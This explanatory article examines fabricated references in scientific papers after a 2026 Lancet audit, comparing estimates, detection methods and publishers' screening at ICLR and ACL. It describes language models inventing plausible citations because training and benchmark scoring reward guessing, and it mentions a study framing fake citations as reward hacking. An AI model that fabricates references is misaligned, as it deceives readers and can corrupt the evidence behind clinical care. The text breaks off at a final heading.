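# Automated reference checks before publication after the 2026 Lancet citation audit

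## The Lancet audit and the measures its authors proposed

Automated reference checking uses software to look up each work a manuscript cites, so that an editor learns before publication whether it exists. On 7 May 2026, The Lancet published a research letter, "Fabricated citations: an audit across 2·5 million biomedical papers", that put pressure on medical publishers to adopt such checks. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University's School of Nursing wrote it with Nir Roguin, Pallavi Gupta, Zhihong Zhang and Laura-Maria Peltonen. They asked publishers to verify every manuscript's references automatically before sending the manuscript to outside experts for peer review.

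The main figures come from papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical literature. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that the team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, counting only references that its system could verify. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one such reference. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the rate rose to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

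The share of papers affected rose roughly tenfold. The "twelvefold" rise cited in press coverage refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Some coverage also misstates the totals. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) misprints the count of fabricated references as 4,406 instead of 4,046, and CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* reports the roughly 4,000 fabricated references as papers.

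### What a reference list is for

A reference lets a reader go from a claim to the evidence behind it. Systematic reviews in medicine cite trials, gathering and weighing all the studies on a question. Clinical guidelines cite the reviews, and doctors follow the guidelines. A doctor is then several steps away from the original study and is unlikely to look it up. If that study is fictional, "the whole structure inherits it", Topaz told Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, has the same worry about reviews, where later writers summarise and cite one unreliable paper until it looks like consensus.

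Nobody has measured how much harm fake references do to patients. Topaz said in a Chinese interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the team did not follow treatment outcomes and makes no claim about them. But some of the fake references already appear in systematic reviews that inform care, Topaz said in the Columbia release, so they could affect treatment.

Many references carry an identifier, a code that points to one record. The most common is the DOI (digital object identifier), a string beginning with "10." that a publisher registers for a paper, book chapter or other scholarly work. Entering a DOI in a browser should lead to the work's page. A PMID is a number that PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, assigns to each work it lists. Software can use either code to look up the work's title, authors, journal and year.

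A working identifier is weak evidence, though, because the record it leads to may have nothing to do with the reference. The audit found invented titles attached to identifiers that led to unrelated papers. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by much the same team, describes a model that gave the exact title of a real cardiovascular study with the PMID of an orthodontics paper. So a check has to compare the record with the reference.

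### How a language model writes a reference to nothing

A language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. This training favours fluent and plausible text over accurate text, and *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this point to citations. References are easy to imitate because their format is rigid, the titles in a field share a small vocabulary, and the same names recur. A model without a search tool can therefore put a real surgeon's name on an invented title and add a suitable journal and a recent year.

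Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain mathematically why some false output is to be expected. They start from an easier task than writing: sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, where half the test statements are true and half are random errors. Any language model can do this sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then prove a lower bound on the model's errors when it writes:

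error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training data around that threshold, and they argue it is small after the first stage of training. The middle term is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. So a model that cannot tell true statements of some kind from false ones will also write false statements of that kind.

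Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has finished only the first stage of training to get such facts wrong at least as often as the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. A paper's fourth author or PMID seems much more like a birthday than a spelling rule.

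A model could still answer "I don't know", but later training tends to discourage this because most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, which is more than the model would get for answering "I don't know".

In the follow-up study, Topaz's team removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models without web search to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a work that the team could not find in any of four databases. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. Usually the first author was correct and the co-authors were invented. This is roughly what one would expect from the birthday argument,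 presumably because other papers repeat the first author's name far more often than the fourth author's.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all its responses, largely because it refused 52.1% of the prompts. Among the prompts it answered, the rate was 21.3%.

The evidence conflicts on whether newer models fabricate fewer references. In the follow-up study, the five models released in 2026 fabricated references 35.3% of the time. But Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report of November 2026, describes a Stanford re-test of 50 known weaknesses on twenty models, in which the newest models hardly ever invented references. Both results may be right, because the tests differed. The Stanford researchers reused the prompts from the papers that first described each weakness. Topaz's team tested models without search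 on specialised passages, 50 of which had been published with a fabricated reference.

Access to a database does not always prevent fabricated citations either. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points to legal research systems that query a case-law database before they answer and still produce them.

How a writer asks for citations also seems to matter. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four AI systems write 36 academic-style documents. Stricter demands for citations were associated with more invalid references, and looser prompts with more unsupported claims. The sample is small, but the finding fits what Topaz told CBS News, that the trouble starts when an author already has a statement and asks the AI for a citation to go with it.

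In the follow-up study, when the models were given a passage that had once contained a fabricated reference, they almost never reproduced that reference and made up a different one. This may be the study's most useful finding for anyone building a check, because a blacklist of known fakes would catch very little. Software has to look up each reference instead.

### Fabricated references, reference errors and unsupported citations

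Writers often use "hallucinated citation" for several faults, which are worth distinguishing because they call for different checks.

A fabricated reference is one whose title matches no existing publication. In a hypothetical example, a manuscript cites Okafor and Lind, "Early walking and delirium after hip-fracture repair", 2023, but no work with that title exists.

This is the Lancet letter's definition, and it leaves the cause open. The letter lists paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible sources. Leaving the cause open is sensible, since fabricated references are older than chatbots. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, investigated a non-existent work that people were inclined to blame on AI, and found it cited in papers dated 2019 and 2021. The definition also makes the editor's job easier, because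 the editor only has to check whether the work exists, not prove who or what made it up.

A reference error is a reference to a real work with wrong details. In an invented example, Okafor and Lind published "Early walking after hip-fracture repair" in 2019, but the manuscript gives the year as 2021 and attaches another paper's DOI. People have always made such errors through carelessness. Systematic reviews have found that about one in four references in medical journals contains some error, according to CIDRAP's account of the letter. A tool that treated every mismatch as a fake would overwhelm editors with typing mistakes.

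AI also produces reference errors, which makes studies harder to compare. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) counts both invented papers and real papers with corrupted details as citation hallucination. It cites Ansari's analysis of 100 hallucinated citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference, in which 66 were total fabrications. Some of the other 34 might well count as reference errors under the Lancet definition.

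An unsupported citation is a correct reference to a real work that does not support the claim. In a hypothetical example, a manuscript cites a 2019 paper by Okafor and Lind as proof that early walking lowers the death rate, but the study measured only the length of the hospital stay. Looking the paper up in a database will not reveal this error, so a person or a program has to read it.

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the audit is "low-hanging fruit" and that the bigger problem is AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete rather than wholly invented. He may be right, but journals should still block invented citations.

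### How Topaz came to the question

Topaz had used an AI chat tool to polish a commentary for a journal. He told 林 that he checked all the citations himself, because he knew such tools invent things, and went through several rounds of revision. The journal's editor then questioned one of the references. The tool had added a work that did not exist, and Topaz had missed it when checking. In his account to CBS News, the reference had also passed several layers of peer review. "I'm an AI researcher. I know about hallucinations," he told Bove, and wondered what happened to everybody else.

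He thought no one had counted how many such references pass peer review and get published, so his team set out to count them.

This is only one anecdote, but it is relevant to what the team went on to propose. The author was an expert, was suspicious, and did check. It is unclear from the published accounts whether he overlooked the fake or the tool added it in a later round, after he had checked. Either way, looking up every reference in the submitted file would have had a good chance of catching it, without depending on an editor noticing it.

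### The four proposals

The letter's authors addressed all four of their proposals to publishers and database operators. In a commentary that The Lancet printed alongside the letter, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two medical journals, instead emphasize that authors must answer for the entire manuscript, including its references. The two positions are compatible, although Topaz's own case suggests that telling authors to be careful will not be enough.

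The first proposal is automated verification at submission, before peer review begins. Peer reviewers judge the argument and do not routinely look up the references. The fake references that the audit found were on topic, correctly formatted and credited to real researchers, so a busy reviewer would have little reason to suspect them. Publishers would have to introduce the automated checks and pay for them. Topaz calls this proposal the most urgent of the four and says that the technology is ready. He sees the obstacles as money and publishers' reluctance to change established workflows. Submission is also a good time to find a fake, since the author is still available to explain it and no other paper has cited the manuscript yet.

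The authors want publishers to screen papers they have already published, which checks on new manuscripts would miss, and to issue corrections or retractions where fabricated references compromise a paper's conclusions. (Bauchner and Rivara would retract more readily.) At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Topaz expects this retroactive screening to be the hardest proposal to carry out, because screening millions of papers is expensive, no single body is willing to take charge of it, and the research community has little incentive to re-examine and correct published work. Better AI models will not solve this problem, because the fabricated references are already in the record.

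The next proposed measure is integrity metadata, a machine-readable note in a paper's database record that warns of a problem with its references. It would alert readers who find an affected paper through an index and would otherwise see no sign of the problem. Someone compiling a systematic review could then filter out or examine the doubtful papers before relying on them. Indexing services would have to add the field and display it. To fill it in, they would have to screen papers themselves or wait for publishers to do so and report the results.

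The last proposal is for the major research-integrity databases to add a separate category for fabricated references. If curators file these cases under broader headings, it is hard to count them, see whether they are becoming more frequent, or tell which journals keep publishing them. The curators would have to make this change, which would probably cost the least of the four. It would make it easier to see whether the other measures were working, though it would not itself stop fabricated references from being published.

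## How many fabricated references there are to catch

Estimates of how many fabricated references get published differ by a factor of about twenty. The Lancet audit produced the lowest estimate, probably because of which references the team could check.

### How the audit worked

Topaz's team began with 2,471,758 papers and 125,615,773 references, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). They took the references from the papers' XML files and kept only those with a PubMed ID (PMID). This excluded 23% of the references and left 97.1 million, or about 39 per paper.

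According to CIDRAP, the software next fetched the record behind each reference's identifier from PubMed and Crossref, the registry where most scholarly publishers register their DOIs, and scored how closely the record's text matched the reference. A series of filters then removed harmless mismatches, with a language model helping to tell likely fabrications from things like informally shortened titles. Finally, the software searched PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work in all fields, for the remaining references. The team counted a reference error if the work turned up under another identifier and a fabricated reference if it turned up nowhere.

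Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical problem. With 97.1 million references, a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of fabricated references the team eventually reported.

The team validated the system on 500 records, using independent human reviewers, and estimated its precision at 91%. If that holds for the whole list, about 360 of the 4,046 "fabricated" references are to real works. In their follow-up study, Topaz and colleagues call the references the audit flagged "suspected fabrications", which seems the right term.

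The Lancet auditors did not measure what share of fabricated references their system caught, so nobody knows how many it missed (Practical Neurology, *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature*, 2026). Checking a random sample of passed references by hand would not have helped much, because the audit found only one fabricated reference in 24,000. Planting known fakes in the data and counting how many the system caught would have been more practical.

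### Papers affected and references fabricated

The table converts the audit's two measures to rates per 10,000 papers.

| | 2023 | 2025 | First seven weeks of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one fabricated reference, per 10,000 papers | 3.5 (one in 2,828) | 21.8 (one in 458), whole year | 36.1 (one in 277) |
| Fabricated references, per 10,000 papers | about 4 | 51.3, last quarter only | 56.9 |

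The number of fabricated references rose about thirteenfold by the end of 2025 and fourteenfold by early 2026. It rose faster than the share of papers affected because affected papers also contained more of them on average, about 1.6 in early 2026 compared with 1.1 in 2023.

Counts of fabricated references are easy to confuse with counts of affected papers. The team found a rate of 16.7 per 10,000 in review articles, 57% higher than the 10.6 per 10,000 in other papers. These rates almost certainly count affected papers, although 林's interview presents them as numbers of fabricated references. The audit found 11.4 affected papers per 10,000 overall, which fits these rates much better than its overall figure of 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000. If the rates counted references, nearly every paper in the audit would have to be a review to produce an overall figure that high.

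Reviews also have longer reference lists, as Topaz said in the interview, so they have more chances to include a fake. If reviews had twice as many references as ordinary articles, they could be 57% more likely to contain a fake and still have fewer fakes per reference.

### Fakes that carry a real paper's identifier

The audit's main weakness is that it covers only references with a PMID. A work that does not exist has no PMID of its own, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if it carried the PMID of an unrelated paper.

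A language model may have written the PMID along with the rest of the reference, or software may have added it later. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report argues that the second is more likely because few journals ask authors for PMIDs. The commenter says publishers or PubMed Central probably attached most of them using matching software that accepts inexact matches.

This is plausible but unconfirmed. If matching software attached the identifiers, the audit's count depends partly on how loose the matching was, and a change in that software between 2023 and 2026 could have altered the trend even if authors' behavior stayed the same.

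*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes the audit's 97.1 million references as having a DOI or a PMID, whereas HealthDay and Practical Neurology mention only PMIDs. The objection applies either way, because an invented paper has no DOI of its own either.

The excluded 23% is about 28.5 million references, and one would expect most of the fakes to be among them. The same commenter reports finding more than 300 suspicious articles just by searching for reference lists that name "Doe J" and "Smith J" as co-authors. In the commenter's example, the DOIs of nine suspect references do not resolve. Nobody seems to have verified the list of articles, but an audit that starts from working PMIDs would miss fakes like these.

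### A much higher estimate

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by matching titles instead of identifiers. It examined 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three are servers for preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The fourth is a 10% random sample of recent papers in PubMed Central.

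They first looked for each title in an index built from OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, another large database of papers, and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were probably not academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the titles again more carefully reduced it to 1.54%. They searched Google Scholar for the rest.

Many real references are still unmatched at that point, because databases have gaps and software misreads titles. So Zhao and colleagues measured how often titles went unmatched before language models came into wide use and attributed any later increase to those models, without trying to identify which references were fabricated. In a made-up example, if 1.0% of titles went unmatched in 2021 and 1.3% in 2025, they would estimate that 0.3% of references in 2025 were fabricated.

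The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose in all four collections. By August 2025 the increase had reached 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. The estimate for 2025 is 146,932 fabricated references, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year.

For the last quarter of 2025, Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the audit. At 39 checked references per paper, that is 51.3 out of about 390,000, or 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% is about twenty times higher. They estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in just over three years of papers.

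The missing identifiers could account for the whole gap. If 0.27% of all references in PubMed Central were fabricated and almost none of the fakes had a PMID, fakes would make up about 1.2% of the references that the audit excluded, a rate that does not seem far-fetched.

Other differences probably contribute. Authors sometimes use a language model to format a reference list, and the model may reword the titles of real works without the authors noticing. In the Nature feature *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) report that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found one of his preprints cited in a dental journal. The cited title resembled his, but the reference named the wrong journal and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. Title matching may count such a reference as fabricated, while a person would probably call it a garbled reference to a real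 work.

If titles have become harder to match since 2022 for other reasons, such as more citations of works that the databases do not cover, Zhao and colleagues' method also attributes that change to language models. By contrast, the audit's filters may have discarded some fabricated references along with the harmless mismatches.

Both teams may have missed fakes that Google Scholar lists. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, which Tay calls dangerous. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so a fake that enough authors had copied would pass their check.

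The audit's figure is best read as a minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' figure as a rough estimate of the total. A journal that publishes 1,000 biomedical papers a year, with about 51 references each, would print about five fabricated references a year at the audit's rate and about 140 at Zhao and colleagues' rate.

### Where the fakes are

In both studies, most affected papers contain only a few fakes. In the audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 papers had one or two. In Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample, the share of papers with up to 10% of references unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. An editor who looks up a handful of references from each list will therefore miss most fakes, so a check has to cover the whole list.

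Highly cited journals publish fabricated references too. Zhao and colleagues ranked the journals in PubMed Central by impact and found the highest rates in the bottom tenth and the lowest in the top tenth. In the tenths between, the rate ranged from 0.11% to 0.24%, with no clear trend.

They also found more fabricated references in papers by small teams and by less published authors. In the PubMed Central sample, last authors on affected papers had published, on average, 27.4% fewer earlier papers than last authors on comparable papers. This average difference would be a poor reason to check only newcomers' manuscripts.

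Existing safeguards remove few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. On arXiv, where moderators screen submissions but do not audit reference lists, an estimated 78.8% got through.

### Nature's sample of 4,000 publications

Naddaf and Quill report a third estimate, which Nature's news team made with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software to publishers. Grounded AI drew a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, with equal numbers per month from each of five large publishers: Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. The sample covered all subjects and included book chapters and conference papers.

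Grounded AI's tool, Veracity, looked for the closest match to each reference and flagged serious problems such as a mismatched title or DOI. The company then gave each publication a risk score based on how many serious problems it had and how typical they were of AI. It had learned what is typical by generating 20,000 papers with two AI models and studying their citation errors.

Nature's journalists checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. In 65 of them, they found at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. In 22, the references pointed to real publications. The journalists could not tell for the other 13, for example because the reference was to a regional journal in another language.

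Sixty-five out of 4,000 publications is 1.6%, or one in 62. Applying that rate to the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025 gives the estimate of more than 110,000 with invalid references. With sampling error alone, the number could be anywhere from about 85,000 to 140,000. The extrapolation also assumes that five big publishers are typical of the rest.

Kathryn Weber-Boer of the analytics company Digital Science told Nature that the true number is almost certainly higher, because smaller publishers have fewer resources for checking. She is probably right. The journalists also checked only the top 100, although the tool had found some risk in a few hundred more.

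The result is much closer to Zhao and colleagues' than to the audit's. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference had risen by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. The smallest increase equals one paper in 50, compared with the audit's figure of one in 458 for 2025.

All three studies looked at published or posted work, but a check before peer review deals with submissions, which seem to contain far more fabricated references. Joe Shockman, chief executive of Grounded AI, which sells the checking tool Veracity, told Nature that it flags about ten times as many potentially problematic citations in submissions as in publications. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected 25% of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. The publisher Frontiers says its checks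 flag possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, though some are false alarms. Computer science conferences have also found fake references in a few per cent of accepted papers.

### Criticisms of the audit

Ella Flemyng, head of editorial policy and research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, called the audit's findings serious but said that many details of the method were missing. She told Retraction Watch that confidence in the result depends less on the headline number than on how the team designed and validated the AI system, how it handled errors, and whether others could reproduce the work.

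This criticism is fair. A research letter is short, and the step that most needs explaining is how a language model helped decide which mismatches were harmless. Retraction Watch quotes no direct reply from Topaz. In the follow-up study, however, Topaz and colleagues classified references using fixed rules and manual review, without a language model. They promised to deposit the scoring script in a public archive but will not release the source passages, because these could identify published papers with fabricated references.

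Mohammad Hosseini called the analysis by Topaz's team "simplistic". The team counted all fake references the same way. In a review article or a study of citation patterns, the references are in effect the data, so a fake one undermines the findings. In other papers, a fake may appear only in a passing remark in the introduction.

Topaz accepts the distinction for deciding which papers to retract. It matters less for counting, because an automated check cannot easily tell how important a reference is, and an editor would want to know about both kinds.

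### Why the number rose

The team did not determine what caused the rise, but they suggest language models, paper mills and changes in which journals PubMed Central includes as possible causes. Topaz told 林 that the causes compound one another because weak checking lets through fake references from any source.

The case that language models are behind the rise in fabricated references rests partly on timing. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024. The team says this fits with language models becoming widely available in late 2022 and 2023, since papers take 100 to 200 days to get from submission to publication.

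This explanation is not very convincing. A paper written with ChatGPT and submitted in early 2023 would normally have appeared before the end of that year. Preprints appear soon after submission, yet Zhao and colleagues, who worked mostly with preprints, also date the steepest rise to mid-2024. They suggest the rise happened because AI search and research assistants began to produce citations automatically. That fits the dates better, although they did not test it.

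There is more direct evidence that language models are involved. Subfields of arXiv whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more fabricated references, and the same was true of individual papers. The correlation across subfields was 0.44, which leaves most of the variation between them unexplained. Nick Morley, co-founder of Grounded AI, says the citation problems his team found in papers from 2025 differ in type from those it saw before language models spread.

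Paper mills account for some of the fakes. CIDRAP describes a suspicious group of 11 papers published in one surgical journal in 2025, which shared two core co-authors and contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as far apart as gene-editing diagnostics, "nanovaccines" and gut bacteria. Topaz told Retraction Watch that fakes are concentrated in large open-access journals and publishers, where others have found that paper mills also cluster. But the audit covered only open-access papers, so it cannot show whether subscription journals do any better. Mills may well use language models too, in which case the two explanations overlap.

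Changes in indexing are the weakest of the three explanations. Adding many badly run journals to PubMed Central would have raised its rate even if no existing journal got worse. That may have happened to some extent, but it could not have caused the rise on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN.

### Whether it will fall

On 28 November 2026, the headline of Retraction Watch's weekly round-up of links, *Weekend reads* (2026), suggested that hallucinated references may be a thing of the past. The Stanford re-test reported in the news that month supports this, since the newest models in it hardly ever invented a reference. Other tests found more invented references, although most used older models.

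The follow-up study by Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models without web search. The five released in 2026 fabricated less than the full set and more often got every detail right (31.8% of responses, compared with 14.9% for the full set).

The fabrication rate also depends heavily on which model an author uses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely refused to answer, fabricated 13.0% of the time. Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, did so 98.4% of the time. At every developer that supplied models of several sizes, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references. Authors who rely on small, cheap models may see little of the improvement in the best models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), which checked 69,557 citations from ten models, likewise found that improvement depended on which company made the model.

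In 2025 OpenAI said that its new GPT-5 produced fewer fake citations, according to Nature's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?*. At the time, newer models built to reason step by step tended to hallucinate more than their predecessors. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, later reported that GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of legal citations in tests, a significantly higher rate than early versions of GPT-4o. It also reported that newer models put more citations in each document, and a model that halves its error rate but writes twice as many references produces as many fakes as before.

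*Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (2025) found that at least a third of the references from GPT-4o with web search were not real in mid-2025. Web search should reduce fabrication, because the model can copy a real record instead of composing one, but it had not reduced it enough by then.

HalluHard, a later benchmark, tests models on 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 30% of cases with search and about 60% without, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Those rates cover false statements in general, so they are weak evidence of how often models fabricate references. Anthropic has also released newer models since then.

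Some systems already avoided fabricating references in 2025. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (Kang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of five systems in April 2025 with ten questions that parents ask about an operation on young boys. OpenEvidence, a specialised medical system, fabricated no references. Neither did Gemini 2.5 Pro, though 85% of its citations pointed vaguely to guidelines. DeepSeek fabricated 33% of its references and the Chinese chatbot Zhipu Qingyan 24%. However, the clinicians who reviewed the answers warned of severe safety problems most often for OpenEvidence.

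The number of fabricated references will depend as much on authors' habits as on the models. Tay argues that almost all the fakes come from people who ask general-purpose chatbots for references instead of using tools that look them up. He cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they paste in ready-made reference entries without checking them.

The published counts are too old to show whether better models have reduced the number of new fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau, but their data run only to August 2025. The audit ends in February 2026, and given the usual publication delay, the papers in its last weeks mostly reflect the models authors were using in mid to late 2025. Any reduction would have begun to appear only in papers published since then. The rate will probably fall as more authors use models that look references up, but publishers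 should not plan on it.

Topaz responded to such hopes in the Retraction Watch report by saying that the "damage is already done". In his interview with 林, he described a worse possibility, in which later papers copy the fake references, developers train new models on those papers, and the models spread the fakes further.

The part about training has little support so far, since the models in the follow-up study almost never reproduced a known fake (only 0.1% of the identifiers matched). Copying between papers is better documented. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. An author or checking tool that searches Google Scholar for one of these references will find an entry for it.

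## When to check, and what publishers do now

Software can look up a reference at any point between the first draft and publication, with about the same effort each time. The later the check, the more work other people have already put into the manuscript. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), a leaflet from the main trade association of academic publishers, places reference screening at submission, with further checks during peer review and after the authors' last revisions. Authors can also check their references before submitting.

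### Checks by the author

Authors can check references most easily, because they know where each one came from and should have the paper to hand. Several tools are free. Naddaf and Quill mention CheckIfExist, which is open source, and bibCheck, which is free to scientists at the French research agency CNRS. The web application CiteAudit allows 500 free lookups a day, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*. That is enough for about ten papers of ordinary length. An author who finds a fake reference at this stage may have to cut the sentence it supported, but loses nothing else.

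Authors who check their references still submit fake ones. Topaz missed one in his own commentary. Brett Duane co-authored the dental paper that cited a garbled version of Cabanac's preprint. He told Naddaf and Quill that he and his co-authors had reviewed and verified all the references ChatGPT suggested, and that the corrupted one got in during drafting. Marie Atallah, a psychologist, published an article on mental health after bowel surgery in which 12 of the 14 references did not exist. She told Retraction Watch in March 2026 that invented sources appeared each time she refined a draft, that she left some in to verify later, and that she then submitted the wrong draft. One reader of that report describes asking a chatbot only to convert a reference list from one citation style to another, and getting back extra references that did not exist.

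So an author should check the exact file they are about to submit, after any AI tool has last edited it. The journal cannot tell whether the author has done this unless it looks up the references itself, and then it no longer needs the author's check.

### Checks at submission

At submission, software checks every manuscript, so fake references can be found before anyone outside the editorial office spends time on it. Most of the cost is probably staff time, because a person has to review the flags. Frontiers flags about 5% of manuscripts. At that rate, a journal with 1,000 submissions a year would have about 50 to review, or one a week. At a small journal, the editor or an assistant would do this. Large publishers have specialists, and STM reports that some research integrity teams, which deal with all kinds of misconduct, have grown from a handful of people to more than 100.

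An editor could save some of that work by rejecting weak or off-topic manuscripts first and checking only those going to reviewers. If that removed half of the manuscripts, the journal in the example would have about 25 flagged ones to examine instead of 50. But authors usually send a rejected manuscript to another journal, and any fake references in it would remain undiscovered. Retraction Watch mentions a paper that was rejected for AI use and later appeared almost unchanged in *World of Media*. A reasonable compromise would be to run the software on every manuscript, send the unconfirmed flags to rejected authors, and have people examine only the manuscripts that would otherwise go out for review.

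Naddaf and Quill take the tenfold drop in problems flagged by Grounded AI's Veracity, from submissions to publications, as a sign that publishers catch a large proportion of them. Zhao and colleagues, however, concluded that journals' publication processes catch only a fraction of fabricated references. Both can be true if most fakes disappear because a journal rejects the whole manuscript, often for other reasons, and few because anybody noticed the reference. Some of those rejected manuscripts will then turn up at other journals.

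### ICLR 2026: a check during peer review

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest AI conferences, checked its 2026 submissions during peer review. In November, ICLR (2025) announced that hallucinated references breached its code of ethics and that it would desk-reject any paper containing them, meaning that the organisers reject it without waiting for the normal decision. Until then, it had relied on area chairs, the senior researchers who each oversee a group of submissions, to find such papers. It planned to use detectors of AI-written text to point them to suspicious papers.

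By this time reviewers had already scored the papers. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, scanned 300 of the roughly 20,000 submissions and published 50 confirmed cases. Some of the affected papers had an average rating of 8 out of 10, which would almost certainly have got them accepted. The scan found cases in one in six papers, but the 300 were probably not typical, because a later screening of the submissions flagged only about one in 20.

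For that screening, the conference used a system that extracted the references from a submission and searched for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web (ICLR, 2026). Alex Cui of GPTZero, which worked with the conference on screening, told Naddaf and Quill that his team had screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 (1.3%) for manual checking. About 1,000 of the 19,525 valid submissions contained flagged citations.

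The program chairs, who run the selection of papers, reported a significant false positive rate. The system would flag a genuine paper, for example, if a submission cited it with its foreign-language title translated into English. So area chairs looked at the flags first, the program chairs then checked every flagged reference, and at least three people examined each affected submission. At two minutes per reference, a single pass through 9,000 flags would take 300 hours. The chairs rejected every submission with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let authors appeal.

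The ICLR chairs declined to tell Naddaf and Quill how many of the 1,000 flagged manuscripts they rejected. But they desk-rejected 779 submissions for violations of all kinds, so they must have cleared at least 220 or so of the flagged manuscripts, unless the authors withdrew them first. Rejecting papers based on the software's flags alone would probably have been unfair to many authors.

Because the check came late, reviewers also spent time on papers that it then eliminated. ICLR's reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four for each valid submission. If the check eliminated 500 papers (a guess that fits under the limit), about 2,000 reviews were wasted.

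### ACL 2026: a check after acceptance

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs a leading annual conference on language technology, found many fake references even later, after accepting the papers. Reviewers for the 2026 meeting had already noticed many non-existent references, and the conference rejected those submissions. The program chairs said in a statement that they then ran an automated check on the final versions of the accepted papers and had human experts confirm the flags. More than 100 papers still cited literature that did not exist, and the chairs rejected them all.

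ACL (2026) received more than 12,148 submissions and accepted 2,296. If the 100 papers were all among those accepted, they made up a little over 4% of the total accepted. The share would be lower if the chairs also counted papers accepted for *Findings*, the conference's companion volume. All 100 papers had gone through peer review by people who knew the field, many of whom presumably knew that fake references were a problem.

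The chairs said they regretted the wasted effort and acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans. ACL's executive later decided that the affected papers must be resubmitted through the normal process, so reviewers will have to review them again. A check at submission would have avoided much of this, though it would have missed any fake references that authors added while preparing the final version.

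Confidentiality may have been why the automated check came so late. The chairs say in their statement that they used an automated system because the accepted papers no longer had to be anonymous. Journals have a similar worry about sending unpublished manuscripts to an outside company. But a journal could send only the reference list, which is enough to look up the references, or run the software on its own machines.

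### A second check before publication

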